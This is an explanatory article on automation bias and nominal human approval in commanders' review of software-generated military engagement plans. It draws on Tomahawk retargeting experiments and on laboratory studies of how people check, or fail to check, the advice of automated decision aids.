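# Automation bias and nominal approval in commander review of machine-generated engagement plans

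## The plan, the approval and the errors at issue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. It has become a concern in military command because software now drafts engagement plans, which propose which weapons to use against which targets, when and in what order. A reviewer, who may be the commander, a delegate or a staff member, then decides whether to approve the plan. A review is substantive when the reviewer has the time, information and authority to find and change a wrong plan, and uses them. An approval is nominal when the reviewer follows the required procedure but would have approved a wrong plan as readily as a right one.

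Planning software of this kind is a type of decision-support system, which filters, ranks or recommends options while the formal decision stays with a person. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, sorts the uses of these systems into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. An engagement plan is prescriptive, though it relies on earlier descriptive work. A prominent American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), all US combatant commands (the headquarters that run American operations by region or function) use it to analyse intelligence and operations data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits it with helping to strike more than 1,000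 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. The number of strikes does not show how many proposals people rejected or changed.

### From sensor report to strike

Suppose a drone films three vehicles at the edge of a town: a truck-mounted missile launcher, a radar and a covered lorry. The example is invented, but the steps follow American practice. The footage joins many other feeds; Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Computer-vision models search the footage and draw a yellow box around each potential target. An analyst then confirms or corrects the labels. This analyst is the first reviewer, but reviews only the labels, checking, for example, whether a vehicle labelled as a launcher is one.

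Target detection can feed very directly into a strike. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes an exercise in which an algorithm picked out an inflatable tank in commercial satellite imagery and the system passed the data to a Marine missile unit, which struck it. Passing the data took 743 minutes, and the Army now says it takes less than one. Much of the time saved was presumably queueing and retyping, but somebody might also have used it to check the target again. The inflatable tank was the correct target in the exercise, but in a war it would be a decoy, and the same label would be a mistake.

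Next, somebody nominates the boxed vehicles as targets. Intelligence staff open a file on each and record what it is, where it is and how destroying it would serve the commander's aims. They may ask other agencies to vet the identification. Vetting everything would swamp those agencies, so commanders reserve it for objects that carry a high risk of mistaken identity or may also have a civilian use. Every target must pass validation, in which a board, or the operations staff when time is short, checks it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

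The next step is weapon-target pairing. Planners work out which weapon, and how many of it, would have the wanted effect on each vehicle, and trained staff estimate the harm to nearby civilians and property. These estimates hold for particular conditions of weapon use, and small changes in those conditions can invalidate them. The most striking gains in speed from software have come at this step. The US Air Force has a model that breaks command and control into 52 choices. DefenseScoop, a trade news site, reports that an experiment called DASH-2 addressed one of them, "match effectors", which means deciding which available weapon system is best for destroying an identified target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) cites a general who said that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten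 in roughly eight seconds. He added that not all of the machine's plans would have worked. The faults were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather, and a reviewer needs some expertise to see them.

An algorithm in Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a given strike, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. For the three vehicles, the software might put first a plan that hits the radar with a rocket, the launcher with a glide bomb four minutes later and the lorry with an armed drone last, with two slower alternatives listed beneath. A factor left out of the comparison cannot affect a plan's rank, and a person reading the ranking may well not notice that it is missing.

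The commander sees much less detail than went into the plan. In the slower, deliberate process, the staff condense each target folder into a brief, add the weapons calculations, the estimate of civilian harm and the expected losses, and present a summary of it all. In the faster process, the commander may see a map with three symbols, a recommended plan with its times and ranges, and a control for approving it. The commander learns of any doubt the analyst had about the covered lorry only if somebody passed it on. The commander can approve the plan, refuse it or approve it with changes.

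Once a plan is approved, it becomes orders, and the unit that receives them does its own detailed planning. This can catch errors in the pairing, which relied on nominal performance figures, because the unit may have better information. The crew then confirm what they are about to hit, which makes them the last reviewers. Software can shorten this stage too. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with the company that its platform can connect sensor to weapon automatically once an operator has approved a target. In one example, a message went to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to release the missile to confirm the engagement. In this brief account from the vendor, a person approves the target and a person releases the weapon, but it is unclear whether anyone examines the pairing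 in between.

### Ten levels of automation

How much of this path belongs to the machine is a matter of degree. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out the possibilities on a scale of ten levels. Mary Cummings, who has studied how people redirect Tomahawk missiles in flight with a computer's help, prints it in roughly these terms:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
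| 1 | Offers no assistance; the person takes all decisions and actions |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Executes that suggestion if the person approves (approval by consent) |
| 6 | Allows the person a restricted time to veto before it executes (approval by veto) |
| 7 | Executes automatically, then necessarily informs the person |
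| 8 | Executes, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Executes, and informs the person only if it, the computer, decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the person |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If the commander's link drops, or another plan takes up the whole of the available minute, the three vehicles are not attacked under approval by consent, but under approval by veto the system launches the weapons. Bode draws the same contrast between a human "in the loop", who has to authorise the release of force, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and may have only a time-restricted veto.

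A single system rarely operates at only one level. Maven's vision models draw boxes around vehicles without human approval, its ranking of strike assets looks like level 3 or 4, and a strike requires a user's order, which is closest to level 5. The level describes whose action, or whose failure to object, releases the weapons, not how good the review is. A reviewer at level 5 who approves a strike after two seconds may well check less than a reviewer at level 6 who spends the whole veto period examining the imagery.

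### The errors

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, which in severe cases persists despite contradictory evidence. In targeting, a reviewer who has both the software's ranking and a weapons officer's separate estimate but reads only the ranking is showing automation bias, even if the ranking is right. When the machine is wrong, the bias most often leads to errors of commission or omission.

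A reviewer makes a commission error by following a wrong recommendation although contrary evidence is available. Suppose the software labels the covered lorry an ammunition carrier, and the reviewer approves the strike even though the live drone feed on the next screen shows families climbing down from it. If no feed, report or colleague had contradicted the label, the approval would not be a commission error, because the reviewer would have acted on bad data and closer attention would not have helped.

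A reviewer makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, the software warns of protected sites near a target, but it shows no warning for a clinic that opened last month because nobody has added the clinic to its data. The day's messages include a report on the clinic, but the reviewer sees no warning and does not check them.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. For example, a reviewer stops opening the source imagery after two hundred correct identifications, and still does not open it when haze makes the identifications worse. Complacency can continue for a long time without an error if the machine happens to be right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete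 with the automated one for the operator's attention. Most headquarters have these conditions.

Researchers define these errors differently. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for overreliance and listed monitoring failures and decision biases as its results. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues classify errors by how the machine fails. They say incorrect advice triggers automation bias and missing advice brings out complacency, which would make the overlooked clinic a case of complacency. But a reviewer who checks diligently can still miss something once, so it seems clearer to keep "complacency" for the habit of checking too little and to call the particular miss an omission error.

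People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is right or more reliable than the alternative. For example, a commander who saw the software misplace a bridge last week might reject its correct plan for the launcher and rely on a hurried manual estimate, so that the rocket hits the houses behind. Kahn and colleagues describe a case involving the US Navy's Aegis combat system in which bias against automation caused harm. A remedy for automation bias that only makes reviewers more suspicious risks increasing algorithm aversion.

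The goal is calibrated reliance, which means following advice to the degree that its accuracy in the case at hand justifies. A reviewer might accept the software's flight times at a glance, because they are arithmetic with a long track record, but insist on seeing the imagery behind an identification made through haze. In some cases, almost complete deference is justified. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who are instructed to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. The example is persuasive for launches but applies less well to targeting. Launches are much alike, and the crew learn within seconds whether the computer was right, whereas a headquarters may never find out who was in the lorry.

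### The test for nominal approval

Bode argues that merely placing a human at the end of a machine process gives only the "nominal appearance" of meaningful control, and Kahn argues that having a human in the loop creates a false sense of security. Both concerns are about whether the human's review would have stopped a wrong plan. An approval is substantive if the review would have done so, even when the plan was right and went through unchanged, and nominal if it would not have, even when the strike succeeded.

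"Wrong" needs some care. A plan is wrong, for this purpose, when information within the headquarters' reach shows that it would hit the wrong thing, use an unsuitable weapon, break a restriction or fail in its timing. The answer can also differ from one kind of fault to another. The same commander might stop a plan that sends a rocket through friendly aircraft and pass one that rests on last year's picture of a building, in which case the approval is substantive as regards airspace and nominal as regards identity. Conscientiousness does not settle the matter either. A careful officer with twenty seconds and no access to the imagery fails the test through no fault of character. (American policy, in Directive 3000.09, asks for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, which is a looser demand.)

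Even if a commander approves 95 plans in every 100, the approval is not necessarily a formality, because a good machine deserves many approvals. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH-3, the successor to the experiment described above, the best machine solutions were 97% viable, while people took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action of which only 48% were viable. These are the Air Force's own initial results, and the machine figure is for the best software in the trial. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 plans of that quality, 970 of them sound and 30 wrong. One reviewer studies them, stops 27 of the wrong ones and mistakenly refuses 19 sound ones. Another refuses 46 at random and by luck catches one or two of the wrong ones. Both approve 954 plans, so the approval rate cannot show which of them reviewed the plans.

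The approval rate becomes informative once someone knows how often the machine is wrong. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) rates the DASH-2 software as on par with human performance, but mentions a case in which a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If human planners did about as badly there as in DASH-3, matching them was not a high standard. Without the adjustment, 30 of every 100 recommendations are invalid, so a reviewer who approves 95 has approved at least 25 invalid ones, however serious the review appears.

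In operations, hardly anyone has the second number, because many wrong plans are never discovered, and those that a reviewer approved and a crew carried out are the least likely to be. Training and tests can supply it through seeded errors, which are known wrong plans placed in the reviewer's stream to see whether the reviewer catches them. Numerical measures of review can then distinguish a diligent reviewer from one who decides at random.

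## Experiments on redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight

An experiment for the US Navy tested reviewers in roughly this way, by giving some of them a recommendation the experimenters knew was wrong. It concerned the Tomahawk, a cruise missile with a range of about 1,000 miles. Operators could not change an older Tomahawk's target after launch. The newer Tactical Tomahawk can communicate in flight, so an operator can redirect it to another target. It reached the fleet in 2004, according to *Tomahawk Fleet Experimentation, Systems Engineering, and Delivering Capability to the Fleet* (Druce, Grebe and Brewer, 2018).

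Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied the new job of redirecting missiles in flight while the Navy was still designing the missile. The Navy foresaw strikes of up to 128 missiles and wanted some of them to circle overhead until a target turned up, such as an air-defence launcher whose position nobody knows until it starts transmitting. The operator must then choose which missile to divert. The missile needs a suitable warhead and enough fuel to reach the target, and the operator must decide before it has flown too far along its present route. Diverting it also takes it away from another target that may matter more.

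Nobody had done this job before. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* describes the difficulty this creates for designers, whose usual methods depend on studying existing work and the people who do it.

### The first designs

In the 1990s, engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built prototypes that recommended which missiles to redirect. In *Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management*, LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues describe software that listed possible remedies when too few missiles were heading for a target and ranked them by rules of thumb. It favored remedies that launched no backup missiles, diverted fewer missiles, and took missiles from low-priority rather than high-priority targets.

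The engineers first tried to show these remedies on the map of the strike, but worried that the operator would mistake a recommended action for something that had already happened, so they moved the recommendations into separate panels. This addresses that confusion, but an operator who knows that a panel contains only a recommendation may still accept it too readily.

LoPresto and colleagues planned four modes of control, including manual, positive and passive control. In manual mode, the software recommends nothing and sends the commands the operator chooses. In the positive and passive modes, it recommends its top-ranked action. Positive control requires the operator's consent, while passive control lets the action proceed unless the operator vetoes it. They thought passive control might suit high-priority targets, or a missile close to the point where the routes to two targets divide.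 Near that point, waiting for approval could lose the option to redirect the missile, which favours passive control, but the operator also has the least time to find a mistake. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, connect a similar veto mode with the Patriot air-defence system's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003.

In the fourth mode the software would act without the operator, continuously adjusting the strike to optimise some measure of its effectiveness. One candidate was to minimise

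E{ w(i) × [PDE(i) − PDT(i)]² }

where, for each aimpoint *i*, PDE is the probability of damage that the strike is expected to achieve, PDT is the probability that the plan calls for, and *w* is a weight for the aimpoint's priority. E stands for the expected value. The software would therefore work hardest to close large gaps at important aimpoints. A solution can be optimal by this measure and still be a poor decision, because the formula has no term for, say, a warning that another launcher will appear in ten minutes.

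### The matrix and the ladder

Cummings and Guerlain gave the operator a table called the decision matrix, with a row for each missile that could still change course and a column for each target. Here is a cut-down version with invented entries. "D" marks a missile's current target, and a time in brackets shows the minutes and seconds the operator has left to decide on a diversion.

| | New launcher | Bridge | Power plant | Runway |
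|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile 1 | (9:30) | D | | (7:45) |
| Missile 2 | | | D | |
| Missile 3 | (5:40) | (6:15) | | D |
| Missile 4 | (8:10) | | D | |

An empty cell means the missile cannot go to that target. Missile 2 cannot go to the launcher, so the operator has to choose among the other three. In the real matrix, the new target's column was red, and rows at the bottom showed how many missiles each target required and any shortage.

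One version of the matrix added a recommendation, shown as a circle beside each candidate missile that ranged from white for a poor fit to solid black for the best. An algorithm calculated the fit from the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and whether the missile could loiter and for how long.

Suppose missile 1 gets the black circle because it would arrive soonest and only the unimportant bridge would go uncovered. The operator then receives an intelligence report that a second launcher will probably appear further north, where only missile 1 can reach it. The operator should now keep missile 1 back and send missile 4, but the algorithm cannot use the report, so the black circle stays on missile 1.

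Cummings and Guerlain drew a decision ladder, a type of diagram Rasmussen developed in 1976, to decide how much of the choice to leave to software. It shows the steps from noticing a problem to acting on it, and what a person or computer has to know after each step. The left side covers the analysis of the situation. An alert arrives, the operator looks at how missiles and targets are paired, and the search for suitable missiles begins. At the top, the operator evaluates the candidates and predicts the consequences of choosing each one, repeating this as often as necessary. The right side covers carrying out the decision: settling on a missile, working out the procedure and sending the command.

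People can take shortcuts across the ladder. If a superior orders the operator to use a particular missile, the operator goes straight from the left side to the right without comparing the candidate missiles. Automation also creates shortcuts, and designers can use the ladder to see what the operator will not have learned as a result.

Not much is lost by automating the left side of the ladder. The search for missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead follows fixed rules, and doing it by hand for 128 missiles would overwhelm anyone. Cummings and Guerlain therefore automated it at level 7 or higher, where the software selects the candidates and then informs the operator. At the top of the ladder, however, no fixed rule determines which missile is best. The operator may know about a launcher that has not appeared yet, or a missile whose communications are failing. If the software recommends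 a missile, the operator can confirm it without considering this knowledge. This could lead to a commission error, though the ladder cannot show how often people would make one.

### The experiment

Seventy undergraduates from a University of Virginia course on human–machine interfaces had about an hour and a half of training, including six practice sessions. Six failed a quiz on the symbols and the matrix, and the other 64 each did two trials about five minutes apart. In each trial, the students heard a scenario, saw a map of the missiles and targets on a classroom screen, and received the matrix on paper. They circled the missile they would send while a fellow student timed them with a stopwatch.

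Each student completed one trial with the ranked icons and one without, and Cummings and Guerlain balanced the order across the group. For half of the students, the aided trial included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its first choice wrong. These students had the information they needed to reject the recommendation, so following it would be a commission error.

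The icons made the students decide faster, and the effect was highly significant (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001). The partial eta-squared of .374 means that the aid accounted for about 37% of the variation in decision times, leaving aside variation the analysis attributed to other factors. Cummings and Guerlain do not give the average times, so it is unclear how many seconds the students saved.

The time students took did not differ significantly between right and wrong recommendations. The times alone do not show what the students were thinking. Those who noticed that a recommendation conflicted with the intelligence and puzzled over it might have taken longer, but others may have read the intelligence, seen at once that the icon was wrong and ignored it.

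Accuracy is the more important result. Over all the trials, accuracy did not differ significantly between students with icons and students without them (p = .222). But when students had icons, they were significantly less accurate if the recommendation was wrong (p = .024). If the correctness of the recommendation had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 24 times in 1,000.

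The two accuracy results are compatible, because the overall figure combines students whom the icons may have helped with students whom they may have misled. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose correctly 81% of the time without icons, 88% with a right recommendation and 62% with a wrong one. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the experiment, accuracy with icons averages 75%, a little worse than without them. If only one in twenty is wrong, it averages almost 87%, which is better. A navy that looked only at average accuracy would then be right, by that measure, to adopt the icons, even though its operators would choose the wrong missile 38% of the time when the software was wrong, twice as often as without icons.

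### How far the result goes

The finding about wrong recommendations is weaker than it looks, because the students who received one also had a harder problem. They had to combine the matrix with a piece of intelligence, and some of them might have chosen the wrong missile even without the icons. Cummings and Guerlain do not report the comparison that would separate the two explanations, between students who had the same scenario and intelligence with and without the misleading icons. They do cite an earlier study of in-flight icing in which pilots with wrong advice did worse than pilots with no advice, which makes their interpretation more plausible.

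The statistics are also a problem. Cummings and Guerlain used McNemar's test, which compares two related yes-or-no results, such as the same person's answers on two occasions. This suits a comparison of each student's aided and unaided answers. But no student received both a right and a wrong recommendation, so comparing the effects of the two means comparing different students, and Cummings and Guerlain do not explain how they paired the results. The p-value of .024 therefore warrants some caution. They report the numbers of right and wrong answers only in a bar chart, so the size of the effect is hard to judge and the test is hard to check. They say that the test does not establish cause and effect, and conclude only that the results suggest a bias.

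The participants were students from a course on human–machine interfaces, and they may have been warier of a computer's advice than most people. They had ninety minutes of training and faced no consequences for mistakes. Combat stress might make operators rely more on the icons, but experience might help them spot the conflict, so it is unclear whether the students' results overstate or understate automation bias among real operators.

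To justify using paper, Cummings and Guerlain cite research which found that paper and computer prototypes of websites give similar results in usability tests. But even if people find the same faults in a web page on paper, they may not defer to a printed circle as readily as to a live display with a clock counting down beside it.

Each student also saw only one aided scenario after training, so the experiment provides little evidence about complacency. If the bias is real, it appeared in people who had seen hardly any of the aid's track record. A longer record of correct recommendations could well strengthen the bias.

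### The design that followed

Cummings and Guerlain decided that the next prototype, a working computer simulation, should find the candidate missiles automatically but not rank them. The software would fill in the matrix, and the operator would choose a missile. They presented this as a cautious starting point for a weapon that nobody had yet operated, and planned to reconsider whether the software should recommend missiles once they had seen how people made the decision.

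They describe the design as level 7 for finding candidates and level 1 for choosing among them, and the experiment as a comparison of level 1 with level 2. In a separate 2004 paper on automation bias, Cummings labels the same two conditions levels 3 and 4. The second pair fits the ten-level scale better. Even without icons, the software narrows the selection to a few missiles, which is level 3, and a black circle comes close to suggesting one, which is level 4. The lower numbers make sense only for the final choice considered alone. The difference matters when comparing studies by level, because "level 1" suggests a person working without a computer, and these operators relied on one for the entire search.

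That search can go wrong too. If the software has an old fuel reading for missile 2, the cell stays empty and the operator never considers what may be the best missile. The experiment did not test for this kind of omission error, since the wrong recommendations all concerned the ranking. Cummings and Guerlain argue that operators don't lose any knowledge they need later when the search is automated. This is reasonable as long as the data behind the search are right, but an operator who sees an empty cell has no reason to check the data.

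Leaving the choice to a person also takes longer. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, accepts that less automation can mean more work, but argues that it keeps operators engaged in the decision and that efficiency should not necessarily come first. Part of her argument is that an interface can become a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from the harm they do, and that they may hand over some of their sense of responsibility to the computer along with the decision. The Tomahawk experiment measured speed and accuracy, so it provides no evidence for or against this moral argument.

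### Tests of the working prototype

Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, reports on trials with 42 Navy personnel. The simulation had two screens. One showed a map and a timeline of the missiles, and the other the decision matrix and a box for instant messages, which Navy ships already used to communicate. The messages included questions such as how many targets had too few missiles, and the experimenters used the answers to measure workload and awareness of the situation. They repeatedly told participants that redirecting missiles came first and that answering messages was the least important task.

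Many participants answered the messages first anyway. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still replying to messages ten seconds after an alert to redirect a missile, and found that they had lower overall scores for speed and accuracy (r = −0.292, p = .008). The correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores, and she treats the analysis as exploratory because she had not planned it. Still, it exposes a weakness in the unranked matrix, which relies on the operator to weigh the candidates. An operator who is busy typing has less time to do so.

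The trials also varied the number of missiles. Cummings and colleagues report that performance was significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets arrived slowly or quickly. In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) tested 42 University of Virginia students with the same three numbers of missiles, which made the study slightly closer to a replication. They did not confirm the earlier estimates of how many missiles a person can handle, but they found the matrix useful compared with an interface without it.

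This supports giving operators a matrix, but it does not show whether the matrix should rank the missiles, because neither set of trials compared ranked with unranked candidates. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the original experiment with the working prototype or with sailors. The closest evidence is early reactions to later displays for assigning missiles to missions. According to Cummings and colleagues, military users generally agreed that a detailed display with little automation gave them too much work, but felt that a graphical display, in which an algorithm had narrowed the options, left out details they needed to understand the problem.

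It is also unclear whether the unranked design was ever installed on a ship. *User-Centered Design* (Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick, 2012) describes how the Johns Hopkins laboratory helped to redesign the Navy's actual Tomahawk control system between 2004 and 2010, after interviews with dozens of sailors. Preliminary tests showed improvements in workload, errors and the number of missiles launched on time, and the Navy planned to field the new interface in 2015. The paper gives no figures for these improvements and, for security reasons, omits details of the operators' tasks, including whether the software recommends a missile.

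## How a reviewer comes to accept a wrong recommendation

The students in the Tomahawk experiment who chose the wrong missile may never have weighed the intelligence report against the black circle, or they may have weighed it and sided with the computer. Their answers would be the same either way. Other experiments, which recorded what people looked at before deciding, suggest that most such errors begin with a lapse of attention.

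*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, presents a model centred on attention. In this model, the machine's reliability, the operator's attitudes and the pressure of other tasks together draw attention away from the raw data. As long as the machine is right, the operator learns that checking less is safe.

In the case of the covered lorry, the reviewer might see the label "ammunition carrier" before seeing the drone footage. The reviewer might then move on to the next plan in the queue without opening the footage, or after glancing at it and missing the families. If the strike went ahead and nobody reported a mistake, the reviewer would have no reason to look harder next time. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

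### The recommendation comes first

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computer's advice. The 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. For half of them, a computer also announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the computer could make mistakes, but said the gauges were always right.

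*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports that students using a computer missed 41% of events in which the gauges or map called for a response but the computer gave no prompt. Students without the computer missed 3% of the same events. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. The result for missed events is stronger because it compares both groups on identical events.

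*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the scores for what appears to be the same experiment. Out of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them. But students with the computer still gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the computer handled properly and lost about six on the other 12. At those rates, the computer would stop improving the total once it failed on roughly one event in five. This comparison weights every event equally, which nobody would do with a list of targets.

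Experienced people can make the same mistake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning from the computer. They had five other indicators of fire to consult, yet in a questionnaire afterwards they said the warning alone was not enough to justify a shutdown.

Skitka concludes that people who follow a computer's wrong instructions have mostly failed to check the other evidence, rather than checking it and discounting it. To test whether people give a computer's recommendations extra weight, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that a computer and the gauges disagreed about which engine had failed. The students read both recommendations side by side, along with how often each source was right, and made 18 choices. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01,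 and the students generally chose the more reliable source.

The written exercise gave the students exact reliabilities and no other tasks, so it shows what people can do under easy conditions. A targeting display rarely offers those conditions. It may show the recommended plan at the top of the screen and require a click to see the imagery, and a reviewer who has already read the plan may open the imagery only to confirm the plan.

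In another of Skitka's written scenarios, students who imagined running a nuclear plant leaned towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and towards the gauges when they indicated the need for one (−0.38). They preferred to act, whichever source supported it. An engagement plan always recommends action, so some apparent deference to the machine may be a preference for acting. The preference may not extend to strikes, however. In a further scenario, about a car with a possible engine fault, it disappeared when acting meant stopping in a dangerous neighbourhood.

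### Where the attention goes

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, could track how their participants checked in more detail. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to find its cause and order a repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a signal that appeared at random.

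Some students diagnosed the faults themselves, and the others had an aid that supplied a diagnosis. Students with an aid could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs. Each stayed visible for ten seconds, so the computer could log what they opened and for how long. One of the three aids left the student to plan the response, another listed the necessary actions, and the third carried them out once the student confirmed.

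All three aids gave the same diagnoses, but students whose aid also did the repair work accepted them sooner. They took an average of 20.9 seconds to order the correct repair, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two aided groups. They also became better at remembering the carbon dioxide entries as soon as the aid was available. This would be expected if people check less and use the freed attention for other tasks. But these students also had fewer repair steps to remember, which could explain the better memory even if they didn't neglect checking.

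Other results make the effect of competing work the weakest part of the sequence. Skitka's students gave the gauges less attention when the computer watched them, but did not get visibly better at their main task of tracking a moving target. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which neither more complex tasks nor interruptions affected the number of bias errors, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Competing work may well encourage people to check less, but people also make these errors without it.

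### Looking without seeing

After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the problem was not too hard for people with this training.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped some of the readings they needed to check it, but the other 11 had opened every one, and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. Students who missed the error spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas those who caught it spent more time, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit.

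In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as the student had responded to a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of 88 students, 11 followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 students who caught the error, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

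Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people look directly at something without noticing it. The comparison may not be quite right. Three of the four students said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis would have led them to expect, when it had been much lower. They may have misread the flow as the number they expected, or read it correctly and misremembered it a moment later. A questionnaire cannot show which happened, and four students are too few to support a firm conclusion.

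Radiologists also made errors when given wrong suggestions, even though the contrary evidence was in the image they were examining. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still gave the wrong rating most of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

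A headquarters' record of which files a reviewer opened is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer examined them properly. A reviewer could open the drone footage, look at it for the usual four seconds and approve the strike on the lorry without noticing the people beside it.

### A record without failures

Parasuraman and Manzey's model includes a loop in which each correct recommendation raises the operator's trust, and higher trust reduces checking. Checking keeps declining as long as the machine keeps working. A failure that the operator notices should lower trust and increase checking.

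The second life-support experiment tested both effects. Half of the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Within each half, some then received five correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one, and others received 20.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis | 3 of 22 |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

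Two of the 44 students who had seen one failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The difference is statistically significant (p < .03), though it rests on only 11 errors. Over the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure also opened more of the necessary readings (97.4% compared with 92.0%).

The number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect. Among students who had seen no failure, the error was less common after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. The students did not open fewer of the necessary readings as the session went on. In the first experiment, they gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, though this looks more like efficiency than carelessness. Reported trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, while the extra checking continued throughout.

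These results count against the idea that people become steadily more careless with each success, at least over an afternoon. A student who has never seen the aid fail seems vulnerable almost from the start. But the longest sessions lasted about two hours, and a headquarters might use the same software for months. There is little evidence on use of that length, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes research on automation bias in modern AI-driven workplaces as limited.

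Overrating the machine is also probably not the main reason people defer to it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses an "overtrust account" of the bias and a "cognitive heuristic account", in which people use the recommendation as a mental shortcut. The behaviour of Skitka's students fits the second account better. They thought the computer's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. Students who made more errors also tended to agree more strongly that the computer had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map (the correlation was .66 for following wrong instructions).

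### Why reviewers miss more of a better machine's errors

If seeing a failure makes people check, then a more reliable machine gives them fewer occasions to learn to check. A reviewer who examines 20 plans has a 54% chance of seeing no wrong plans if 3% of plans are wrong, and an 82% chance if 1% are. When the more reliable machine does make a serious error, the reviewer is therefore more likely never to have seen one before.

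Even a perfectly attentive reviewer would miss a larger share of a better machine's errors. Psychologists often model a decision as a gradual accumulation of evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer keeps a score that starts at zero. Each piece of evidence moves the score one step towards approval or refusal, and the reviewer decides when it reaches ten steps in either direction. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to the correct decision. This reviewer approves about 2% of wrong plans.

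Suppose the machine's recommendation gives approval a head start of six steps. The evidence must then move four steps to reach approval and 16 to reach refusal, so one could equally say that the recommendation has shifted the reviewer's thresholds. The reviewer now approves about 20% of wrong plans.

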